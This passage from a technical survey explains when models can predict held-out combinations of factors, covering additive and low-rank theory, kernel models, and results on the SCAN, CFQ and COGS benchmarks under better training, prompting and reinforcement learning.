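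This kind of theory is mostly missing for large models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute dating from 2025 or later, starts from the same premise that infinitely many functions match the training data and inductive biases decide which one a model learns. It describes most current explanations of why language models fail outside their training distribution as after-the-fact stories rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. Its open questions include which optimisers and architectures bias models towards helpful or deceptive behaviour, and how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights.

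## Assumptions that let a model predict combinations it has never seen

A model can predict a missing combination if its developer knows how the factors combine, or if other training cases reveal it. Take two factors with two values each, and suppose the training data give the right answer for three of the four combinations:

| | Second factor = 1 | Second factor = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor = 1 | 2 | 6 |
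| First factor = 2 | 3 | ? |

Suppose an answer depends on two factors, each set to 1 or 2, and the training data leave out the case where both are 2. The answer is 2 when both factors are 1, 3 when only the first is 2, and 6 when only the second is 2. If the factors' effects add, changing the first from 1 to 2 raises the answer by 1, so the missing answer is 7. If the effects multiply, the same change raises the answer by half, so the missing answer is 9. Both rules fit the three known answers exactly, so the prediction depends on whether we assume the effects add or multiply.

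The choice of assumption changes the prediction. Suppose a symptom affects 2 per cent of patients who take neither of two drugs, 3 per cent of those who take only the first and 6 per cent of those who take only the second. A doctor who assumes that the risks add will expect 7 per cent of patients on both drugs to have the symptom, while one who assumes that they multiply will expect 9 per cent. If the drugs interact, the true figure could be far from both predictions, such as 0 or 50 per cent.

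Several theorems give conditions under which a model that fits the combinations in its training data must also predict the missing ones correctly. Each theorem pairs an assumption about the true rule with a requirement about which combinations occur in training.

### Effects that add

An additive function has the form $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own factor. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves that such models can extrapolate to new distributions under two conditions. Each factor's own distribution must be similar in training and in use, though the combinations of factors may differ far more. The covariance matrix of the factors, which describes how they vary together, must also be well-conditioned. This rules out training data in which one factor nearly determines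 another.

An additive model can fit the training data perfectly and still be wrong by any amount on unseen combinations, even when each factor has the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose training contains only the combinations (1,1) and (2,2), equally often, and all four combinations are equally common in use. Each factor then takes each of its values half the time in both settings. Raising the effect of the first factor's value 2 by any amount $c$ and lowering the effect of the second factor's value 2 by the same amount leaves the predictions for both training combinations unchanged, but it raises the prediction for (2,1) by $c$ and lowers the prediction for (1,2) by $c$.

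With weaker correlation the damage is limited. If the truth and the model are both additive, so is the model's error. Code the two values of each factor as $-1$ and $1$, equally common, and write the error as $as_1+bs_2$. If the factors have correlation $\rho$ in training, the mean squared error there is

$$a^2+b^2+2\rho ab\;\ge\;(1-|\rho|)(a^2+b^2).$$

If the factors are uncorrelated in use, the mean squared error is $a^2+b^2$, which is at most the training error divided by $1-|\rho|$. A correlation of 0.5 in training can double the error, and one of 0.99 can multiply it by 100.

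The result covers held-out combinations, which the bound for a changed mix of familiar cases does not. Dong and Ma believed it was the first such result for nonlinear models, and they called their assumptions stylised.

When each factor has a short list of values and the data contain no noise, there is a simple test of coverage. Draw a dot for each value of each factor, and a line between two dots if their combination occurs in training. If the lines connect all the dots, the training data determine an additive function in every cell. The grid of shapes and colours passes this test. If each kind of picture had a numerical answer, such as the time people take to name it, then an additive rule would give

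$$f(\text{blue triangle})=f(\text{red triangle})+f(\text{blue rectangle})-f(\text{red rectangle}).$$

The training set of (1,1) and (2,2) fails the test because its two lines do not meet. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum to train classifiers.

### Tables of low rank

The multiplicative answer is $3\times6/2=9$. This is the simplest case of matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table by assuming that the table has low rank. In a table of rank one, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. In a table of rank $r$, each row and each column has a list of $r$ numbers, and each entry is found by multiplying its row's list by its column's list item by item and adding the products. An additive table has rank at most two, because the row list $(u,1)$ and the column list $(1,v)$ give $u+v$.

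Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, studied tables divided into four blocks, of which the bottom-right one is missing:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}M_{11}&M_{12}\\M_{21}&M_{22}\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the data contain no noise and the top-left block has the same rank as the whole table, then $M_{22}=M_{21}M_{11}^{+}M_{12}$, where $M_{11}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $M_{11}$. When each block is a single cell, this is the calculation that gives 9.

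The rank condition on the top-left block is essential. Suppose the true lists are $(1,0)$ for the rows and columns in the first half of the table and $(1,1)$ for those in the second half. The answer is then 1 in the three known blocks and 2 in the missing one. A model that learns $(1,0)$ for every row and column fits the known answers perfectly but predicts 1 in the missing block. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any feature that matters in the missing block also varies enough in the top-left block. That assumption fails here because the second number is zero throughout the top-left block.

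They also give the reverse example. The truth is 1 everywhere, which satisfies the assumption, but the model learns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It again fits the training data perfectly but predicts 2 where the truth is 1. The assumption restricts only the true rule, so plain ERM can still select a model with an unnecessary second number.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore train in two stages. They first fit a model with longer lists than necessary, measure how much each direction contributes within the top-left block, and drop the weak ones. They then train a smaller model on the training labels and the reduced model's predictions in that block. In the example, the second number contributes nothing there, so the procedure drops it and the final model predicts 1 everywhere. The procedure needs extra unlabelled combinations from the top-left block, which are usually easy to get because that block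 is part of the training data.

The proof splits the error in the missing block into three parts, due to wrong row lists, wrong column lists, and both together. The training data include the lower rows' entries in the left-hand columns and the right-hand columns' entries in the upper rows. Those left-hand columns and upper rows contain every feature that matters, so a serious mistake in a list would have caused errors in a known block.

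Real tables rarely have an exact rank and tend to contain a few strong patterns followed by a long tail of weaker ones. If the strength of the $i$th pattern falls at least as fast as $i^{-(1+\gamma)}$, the guarantee for ordinary one-stage training requires $\gamma$ above 3. It also requires the learned lists to be well-conditioned, which Simchowitz and colleagues could not ensure in general. The two-stage method works for any positive $\gamma$.

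### Learned parts and a known rule for combining them

Sometimes the developer knows how the parts of a case fit together but not what the parts are like. In a picture of two objects, for example, the nearer object covers the farther one. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, write such a rule as

$$f(z)=C(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)).$$

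Each $z_k$ describes one component, $\varphi_k$ turns that description into an output such as a picture of the component alone, and $C$ combines the results. The model has the correct $C$ built in and must learn the functions $\varphi_k$. In the opening table, a model with addition built in would predict 7, and a model with multiplication built in would predict 9.

The theorem assumes two things about the training data. Every value that a component takes in use must also occur somewhere in training, and the training cases must together show every part of each component. The second assumption matters when one object hides another. If a triangle always covers the left half of a circle, the model can't learn what that half looks like, however much it trains. The triangle has to move enough for every pixel of the circle to show at least once.

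The proof follows what happens to the output when one component's description changes slightly. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial\varphi_k}\,\frac{\partial\varphi_k}{\partial z_k}.$$

The data determine the left-hand side, and the first factor on the right comes from the known rule. If enough training cases share the same $z_k$, one can solve for the remaining factor, the slope of $\varphi_k$ at that point. Doing this at every point and integrating from one known value recovers all of $\varphi_k$. A model that matches the training data exactly must therefore have the right parts, and because it also has the right $C$, it predicts every combination of them correctly. The slopes are used only in the proof, and ordinary supervised training is enough to fit the model.

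Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with images of two simple shapes, each with its own position, shape, size and colour. Two models with about the same number of parameters had to draw each image from these properties. One was a single network, and the other had a separate network for each shape and a built-in rule for overlaying the shapes. The scores below are $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and a negative score means the model did worse than always drawing the average image.

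| Training images | Model | New images like those in training | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One shape varies at a time | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One shape varies at a time | Separate parts, known rule | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The same, with some values missing | Separate parts, known rule | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network could draw all the combinations when trained on a random sample of them, so a lack of capacity does not explain its failure in the second row. There, it fitted the narrower training set without learning parts that it could recombine. In the last row, the errors were concentrated at the missing values, as the theory predicts. When the two shapes were so alike in training that parts of the farther one were never visible, the score on all combinations fell to 0.589 and varied widely between runs.

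Wiedemer and colleagues also tested a case that violates the theorem's conditions. They let each component be partly transparent, so no training set could meet the second requirement, yet the model scored 0.979 on all combinations. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The guarantee requires a perfect fit to the training distribution and does not bound the error when the fit is imperfect. It also assumes that every training image is labelled with the true properties of each component and that the developer knows $C$. Knowing $C$ is realistic for overlapping objects or instruments playing together, but much less so for language, where a model has to learn how the meanings of words combine.

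### When nobody has labelled the factors

Most images come without labels for the objects in them and their positions. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can sometimes learn these factors without such labels. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into the image. The list is divided into blocks, and the decoder must be additive, meaning that it makes a separate image from each block and adds these images to produce the output.

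In one of their examples, two balls move up and down, but no training image shows both high. A model that has learned one block for each ball can still generate that image by combining a block value for a high first ball with one for a high second ball. They call this Cartesian-product extrapolation, after the set of all pairings of values that occur separately.

For this to work, each learned block must correspond to one ball, not a mixture of both. When a decoder is additive, moving one ball changes the pixels in the same way wherever the other ball is. If the pictures of the balls change in a sufficiently nonlinear way as they move, a block that mixed the two would break this property. With a linear decoder, the model could learn mixed quantities instead, because any sum of linear effects of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is also a sum of linear effects of $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. The factors may be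 correlated, and the set of combinations in training can have almost any shape.

The guarantee fails if one ball passes in front of the other, because the pixels where they overlap are no longer a sum. This limits the theory in practice, since most methods for separating objects use masks to assign each pixel to an object, and masked decoders are not additive. The theory also excludes images of two indistinguishable objects, because swapping them changes the factors but not the picture. On simulated data that suited the theory, an additive decoder separated the factors and generated images of new combinations, while a non-additive one did neither.

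Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that their results cover any known one-to-one transformation of a sum. If effects multiply, for instance, taking logarithms turns them into effects that add. For the values 2, 3 and 6 in the opening table, adding effects on the original scale gives 7 and adding them on the logarithmic scale gives 9, so choosing between the two predictions means choosing the scale on which effects add.

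### When separate features are not enough

A natural hope is that a model will recombine factors correctly if its internal representation already keeps them apart. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, examined this for kernel models. A kernel model predicts by comparing a new case with every training case:

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

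The similarity measure $k$ is fixed, and training determines only the weights $a_i$. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositional if the similarity of two cases depends only on which factor values they share.

They proved that such a model can respond to a new case only by adding up numbers, one for each part of the case that occurred in training. A part can be a single factor value or a combination of several. They call this "conjunction-wise additivity". With only two factors, the only familiar parts of a held-out pair are its two single values, so the model must treat the factors as additive.

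This rules out some tasks that people find easy. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model must give a positive answer for two items of the same group and a negative answer otherwise. If it has never seen the pairs (A,C), (D,F), (A,F) or (D,C), its answers to them have the form $u(\text{first})+v(\text{second})$, so

$$f(A,C)+f(D,F)=f(A,F)+f(D,C).$$

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. No amount of training on other pairs, such as A with B and B with C, changes this. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that these kernel models cannot infer "A matches C" from "A matches B" and "B matches C".

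A kernel model can also fail at a task that it is able to represent. One cause is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call memorisation leak. Suppose a model of the opening table has one feature for each factor value and another for each complete pair, and training picks the smallest weights that fit. The pair features allow it to store part of each answer separately, and a missing pair gets no benefit from what the model stored for other pairs. If $w$ is the strength of the pair features and $m=2+w$, the prediction for the missing cell works out as

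$$\frac{9m-4}{m^2-2}.$$

Without pair features ($w=0$) this gives the additive answer, 7. With $w=0.1$ it gives 6.2, and with $w=1$ it gives 3.3. The model fits the three known cells perfectly in each case.

The other cause is shortcut bias, in which an accidental pattern in the training data leads the model to depart from the true rule. Suppose colour determines the answer in context A (blue is 1, red is $-1$), while shape determines it in context B (triangle is 1, circle is $-1$). Of the eight combinations, training leaves out only the blue circle in context A, whose answer is 1. Shape alone predicts six of the seven training answers. A kernel model with equally strong features for single values, pairs and complete triples fits all seven training cases, but its learned weights rely more on shape than on colour, and it answers $-0.12$ for the missing case. Without features for complete triples,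 it would have answered 1, so memorisation also contributes to this failure.

Kernel models have fixed features, while neural networks change theirs during training, so the theory does not automatically apply to neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on tasks with a similar structure and found that the theory captured their behaviour. In those experiments, the networks still had these failures even though they learned their own features.

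### Richer interactions

Sums describe many real interactions poorly. For example, a picture of a peacock eating rice is more than a picture of a peacock added to a picture of rice. But if a theorem allows any interaction at all, we cannot use it to predict the missing combination, because the interaction might appear nowhere else. Researchers have recently looked instead for other evidence of the interaction in the training data.

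Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, find it in cases that share smaller parts. A model that has never seen a peacock eat rice may have seen a chicken do so, and both birds have beaks. In their framework, a text description sets high-level concepts such as "peacock" and "rice", which produce lower-level ones such as "beak" and "colourful tail", and these in turn produce the image. Each lower-level concept $z$ has direct causes, or parents, written $\mathrm{Pa}(z)$. A new combination $d$ is within reach if, for every such $z$, some training combination $\tilde d$ satisfies

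$$\operatorname{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z)\mid d)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(\mathrm{Pa}(z)\mid\tilde d).$$

During training, each small step of the process must have received all the inputs that it will receive for the new combination. Different steps can rely on different training cases, so the model can learn pecking from the chicken and the tail from ordinary pictures of peacocks. Each step then works on familiar inputs, even though the whole combination is new. The steps can have any form, so the theorem allows interactions that additive models exclude. Kong and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier extension of additive models that allows only polynomial interactions.

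The condition fails if a step depends directly on the whole bird and the food, because no training case gives that step a peacock together with rice. The condition is easier to meet when each step has few direct causes, and Kong and colleagues conclude that such sparse structures generalise better. Their analogy also depends on peacocks pecking much as chickens do. If a peacock's beak took values that no other bird's beak had taken near food, the model still could not predict a peacock eating.

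A model must also recover this hierarchy from pictures and captions. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible under further conditions, including that each image determines both the hidden concepts behind it and the random influences that helped to produce it. They then apply the ideas to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. They treat the steps as levels of the hierarchy and add a penalty that encourages each concept to affect only a small part of the image. These changes significantly improved results on benchmarks of new combinations. The improvement supports the design, but the penalty could help even if real images lack the assumed hierarchy.

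*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) takes its evidence from the noise in the data. In the simplest version of its model,

$$Y=g(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\text{noise}),$$

where $g$ is an unknown nonlinear curve that always rises or always falls. Because the noise enters before the curve is applied, the spread of the outcomes contains information about the curve's shape.

Suppose the three known answers in the opening table are typical values around which the outcomes vary. If $g$ is a straight line, the effects add and the outcomes vary equally in every cell. If $g$ is exponential, the effects multiply and the outcomes vary three times as much around 6 as around 2. We could then use the spread in the known cells to tell whether the missing answer is 7 or 9, which the three typical values alone don't determine.

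The noise also lets a model learn the curve over a wider range. Suppose $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ and training varies one factor at a time from 0 to 1. Without noise, the data cover $g$ only for inputs between 0 and 1, but predicting the combination $(1,1)$ requires $g(2)$. If the noise can add as much as 1 to the input, some training outcomes come from $g(2)$. A model must learn the whole distribution of outcomes to use this information, so the method trains with a loss that compares distributions instead of averages. The full model also has an additive part for effects that don't interact.

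All this depends on whether the noise enters before or after $g$. Most regression models add it after $g$, as measurement error, and its spread is then the same in every cell whatever the shape of the curve. Equal spreads therefore cannot distinguish a straight line with noise added before $g$ from a curve with noise added after it. Even if the noise enters before $g$, it may be too weak for the training data to reach the part of the curve needed to predict the new combination.

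### Whether real data and ordinary training meet the conditions

Developers can partly check an assumption such as additivity. The grid of shapes and colours includes all four combinations of rectangle and triangle with red and green. With numerical answers, additivity requires

$$f(\text{red rectangle})+f(\text{green triangle})=f(\text{green rectangle})+f(\text{red triangle}).$$

If the two sides differ by more than noise can explain, the answers do not add on that scale. If they agree, additivity becomes more plausible for blue triangles, but blue and triangle might still interact as no other pair does. Similarly, two drugs may interact harmfully even if each combines harmlessly with every other drug in the records. Even this partial check is impossible in the opening table, because three cells do not make a complete square.

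Training is a separate obstacle. The theorems for additive functions, known rules and additive decoders apply to models with the right structure built in, and several of them assume a perfect fit. A standard network can represent the same functions but will not necessarily learn them, as the single network's score of −0.500 illustrates. It might still learn an additive function without having addition built in, because Abbe and colleagues' low-degree bias would push an ordinary Transformer towards an additive answer. On the opening table, that answer would be near 7, even if the true rule is multiplication.

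## Experiments with held-out combinations in language and symbolic tasks

Standard networks have no built-in rule for combining factors, so only experiments can show whether they learn one from data. The cleanest experiments use artificial languages, because a researcher who generates every sentence knows exactly which combinations are missing from the training data. Small networks trained on these languages usually get nearly all randomly chosen new sentences right, but their accuracy can fall below 20 per cent, sometimes to almost zero, when a whole type of combination is left out of training. Researchers have since raised many of these scores through better training settings, pretraining on large amounts of text, or step-by-step prompts, though some of these methods supply information that the original tests withheld.

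### SCAN: translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
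| jump around right | RTURN JUMP, four times over |

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and write the actions one at a time. They compared 180 versions, each trained only on SCAN. The table gives the percentage of test commands translated without mistakes, for the version that did best overall and for the best version on each test.

| Test | What training left out | Best overall | Best on this test |
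|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20 per cent of commands | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Length | Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 13.8 | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | Every longer command containing "jump" | 0.08 | 1.2 |

The random test is easy because a random sample seldom leaves out a whole type of combination. The best overall network handled about 93 per cent of new commands correctly even when it was trained on only 4 per cent of the language, or about 840 commands.

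In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" only as a complete command, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command. A learner that knows the rule that "$x$ twice" means doing $x$ two times needs only one example of "jump". The networks had not learned such a rule in a form they could apply to a new verb. This may be because their internal representation of "jump" was unlike those of the other verbs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk", but "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with any training command.

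"Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". The training data therefore contained LTURN in many different action sequences, but JUMP only by itself.

Lake and Baroni suspected that people would pass the "jump" test, but they accepted that a network might lack evidence that "jump" works like "walk". They therefore added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of these, the network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent, though a learner that had found the rule would need fewer examples.

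Even the 90 per cent score on "turn left" is weak evidence that the network learned a rule. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, responded to the original paper by arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, which would mean that even a high score needs support from other tests.

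The length test mixes two problems, because the model must write a longer answer than any in its training set and also combine patterns that it has never seen together. For example, "jump around left twice" takes 16 actions and "walk opposite right thrice" takes nine. Each is short enough for the training set, but any command that joins them needs 25 actions and is therefore left out. The networks failed partly because they ended their answers at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced them to write answers of the correct length, the best score on this test rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

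### CFQ: keeping the parts and changing the combinations

SCAN's grammar is tiny, and each of its tests leaves out one hand-picked kind of command. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a richer language and a general way to split it into training and test sets. Their data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, that a model must translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules produced each one.

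The rules are the "atoms" of the data set, and the ways in which they fit together are its "compounds". If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms in a new compound. Keysers and colleagues looked for divisions of the data in which the training and test sets have nearly the same mix of atoms but very different mixes of compounds. They measured the difference between two mixes, with shares $p_k$ in training and $q_k$ in the test, as

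$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

For atoms they set $\alpha=0.5$ and kept $D$ at or below 0.02. For compounds they set $\alpha=0.1$, which makes $D$ depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training. With only two compounds, equally common in the test, $D$ is 0.13 if one of them makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 0.46 if that compound is missing.

An algorithm builds the two sets one question at a time, choosing each question to raise the compound difference while keeping the atom difference low. The resulting maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits have a compound difference of about 0.7. Three kinds of network scored 97.4 to 98.5 per cent on a random split of CFQ but only 14.9 to 18.9 per cent on the MCD splits, despite about 96,000 training questions. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the query, for example by ignoring the word "female" in a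 question about a female film producer.

Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate values of $D$. Accuracy fell steadily as the compound difference grew, and $D$ accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy between splits. Differences in length between training and test questions accounted for 11 to 22 per cent.

In an MCD split, a test compound may also occur in training, though less often, so the split is not a pure test of held-out combinations. The paper that introduced COGS, another data set, also objects that the training and test sets may not differ in any way a linguist would recognise.

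### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, had models translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled", for instance, becomes a formula stating that something is a cat and is the agent of a smiling event. The 24,155 training examples leave 21 gaps, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each. These are four of them:

| Gap | In training | In the test |
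|---|---|---|
| Noun in a new role | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| Verb in a new form | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
| Longer phrase in a new role | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| Deeper nesting | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |

The hedgehog and muffin examples involve lexical gaps, in which a familiar sentence structure contains a word that is new to it. The cake and nested-clause examples involve structural gaps, in which the sentence structure itself never appeared in training.

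All three of Kim and Linzen's networks scored between 96 and 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences. On sentences that tested gaps in the training data, the Transformer averaged 35 per cent and the two recurrent networks averaged 32 and 16 per cent. Scores were lowest on structural gaps, at or near zero. Making the Transformer five times larger did not help. Showing each new word in 100 training sentences instead of one raised scores considerably, but only on lexical gaps.

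*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) found the same divide across a wider range of models. Many kinds of network could fill lexical gaps, but only systems designed to work with sentence structure could fill structural ones. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes lexical generalisation as little more than "smart template filling", since a model can reuse the formula of a familiar sentence and change a word.

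*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that a model could score low on COGS even if it understands the sentences. COGS is supposed to measure whether a model works out meanings, but it scores the exact text of a formula, and the same meaning could be written in many different notations. *ReCOGS* identifies three incidental details of the notation that strongly affect performance.

Kim and Linzen had considered one version of this worry, that unfamiliar numbers might cause the errors on deeper nesting. Their formulas number each object by its position in the sentence, so deeper sentences need numbers that were rare or absent in training. But only 0.5 per cent of these errors had the right structure with wrong numbers, while in 90.3 per cent the network ended its output too early. These figures make unfamiliar numbers a less likely explanation, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to length.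 The correct formulas for deeply nested sentences are up to 480 symbols long, and the longest in training had 153.

### What better training settings changed

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) suspected that many of the low scores came from settings researchers had copied from machine translation. They kept the training data the same and changed only how Transformers learned from them.

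One of these settings was early stopping, which ends training once the error on a validation set stops falling. Kim and Linzen's validation sentences came from the training distribution, and their networks soon handled them almost perfectly, so training stopped while performance on the held-out combinations could still improve. When Csordás and colleagues turned early stopping off in the original program, the Transformer's score on those combinations rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Other adjustments, such as changing the scale of the numbers that represent words and positions, raised it to 81 per cent.

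These results illustrate how little the training data determine a model's predictions for the combinations they leave out. In one comparison, three versions of the Transformer that differed only in that scale all scored 100 per cent on ordinary validation sentences, but 62, 78 and 80 per cent on the held-out combinations.

The 81 per cent does not necessarily reflect progress on every kind of gap. Eighteen of the 21 gaps in COGS are lexical, so a model that filled all of those and none of the three structural ones would score 86 per cent.

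For SCAN, the important change concerned position. A standard Transformer labels each word with its place in the sequence, such as 23rd, and has never met the label for a place beyond the end of its training sequences. Csordás and colleagues used relative positions instead, which tell the model how far apart two words are. They also moved the cut-off between training and test commands, which separates the two problems in the length test. These are the scores of their best type of model at each cut-off:

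| Longest action sequence in training | Accuracy on longer sequences (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 22 (the original test) | 20 |
| 24 | 12 |
| 25 | 71 |
| 26 | 100 |

With a cut-off of 26 actions, the training data include patterns that the original test withholds, and the model can write sequences of up to 48 actions without error. With the original cut-off, 80 per cent of the test commands contain patterns missing from training, and the model gets 20 per cent of all test commands right. Relative positions thus largely solved the problem of writing longer answers from familiar patterns, but not the problem of combining patterns for the first time. On CFQ's MCD splits, the average score rose only from 19 to 20 per cent.

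All these tests were zero-shot in the sense that training included no examples of the held-out combinations. However, COGS and SCAN have no separate validation set for these combinations, so Csordás and colleagues looked at test scores while studying which settings worked. Keysers and colleagues had warned that tuning on the test distribution shows only that an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way. Csordás and colleagues agreed that this was a risk and called for future data sets to include a validation set of held-out combinations.

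### Meta-learning: practice on many small languages

In 2018 Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised on many tasks with similar rules, an approach called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2023 they applied this approach by training a network on puzzles in invented languages. For each puzzle, the network received some worked examples of the language and then had to interpret new expressions in it. Memorising meanings didn't help, because they changed from puzzle to puzzle.

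Each new expression was a combination held out from the examples in its puzzle, but earlier puzzles had already trained the network to recombine words. Each training case is a whole puzzle, so a new puzzle of the same kind is much closer to the training distribution than a new "jump" command was in SCAN. Ordinary ERM over puzzles can therefore be enough to solve it. Woydt and colleagues found a large overlap between the training and test puzzles, which is consistent with this interpretation.

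Meta-learning therefore needs a suitable supply of puzzles instead of a built-in rule. Whoever writes the puzzles must already know roughly how the parts of the target language combine.

### Prompts that break a problem into steps

A large pretrained language model can attempt these tasks without further training, from a prompt containing a few solved examples. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues achieved 99.7 per cent accuracy on SCAN with a method called least-to-most prompting. Eight examples show the model how to split a command into simpler ones. For instance, "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". Another 14 examples show the model how to translate commands. It then translates the simpler commands in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt.

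Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, extended the method to CFQ and COGS with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code as well as text. English is harder to split than SCAN, and the right translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A series of prompts has the model identify the clauses and phrases of the sentence.
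2. A search program picks solved examples that between them cover as many of these parts as possible. For CFQ it draws on 1,000 random training questions and uses 4 to 35 of them per question. For COGS it draws on 89 hand-picked sentences, in addition to 28 fixed ones.
3. The model translates a sequence of increasingly complex sentences, ending with the original.

The procedure scored 95.0 per cent on CFQ's MCD splits, against 90.9 per cent for the best earlier system, which had a specialised architecture and used all the training data. On COGS it scored 99.2 per cent.

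To see what the splitting contributed, Drozdov and colleagues tested Codex with three kinds of prompt on 500 questions from one MCD split. Codex scored 80.8 per cent with solved examples alone, 87.2 with intermediate reasoning steps added, and 94.4 with the full procedure. On the same split, T5-3B, the largest standard pretrained model in their comparison, scored 65.0 per cent after training on the whole training set. Codex therefore already did well on these questions without help in splitting them.

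The solved examples in the prompts all came from the training side of each split, so in that respect this work was zero-shot in the sense used here, although people who write about prompting reserve the term for prompts without solved examples. But the researchers supplied structure too. Some COGS sentences contain up to 12 nested clauses. For these, the model is prompted to remove the outermost clause, and a program outside the model repeats this until none is left, so the model handles only one familiar step at a time. Drozdov and colleagues also replaced the database's codes with readable names and used a simpler notation for COGS formulas. In light of *ReCOGS*, the simpler notation may also have helped.

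The contents of Codex's pretraining data were also uncertain. Drozdov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers, because plain prompts did worse and the procedure creates intermediate sentences that the data sets do not contain. These reasons count against simple copying, but Codex would still have been trained extensively on English and database queries, unlike Kim and Linzen's networks.

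### Rewarding whole answers

Developers can also fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on examples of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting each successive word of the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested whether rewarding only the complete answer would improve recombination. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two open models with seven to eight billion parameters, then continued with reinforcement learning on the training portion of each split.

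For each training input, the model writes eight answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a value of about $+1.7$ and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model has no better answer to learn from. Fu and Liu also tried a graded reward that gives partial credit for using the right parts or the right pattern.

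| Test | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: simple reward | Llama: graded reward | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: simple reward | Qwen: graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

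Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but most of the gains were small. On the SCAN length test, Fu and Liu also let the models make several attempts and counted a command as solved if any attempt was right. The fine-tuned model solved 11.0 per cent of commands with one attempt and 23.8 per cent with ten. After training with the graded reward, it solved 23.9 per cent with one attempt and 24.4 per cent with ten. These results suggest that reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to give correct answers it could already produce occasionally, but added hardly any new ones.

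### Practising compositions of string functions

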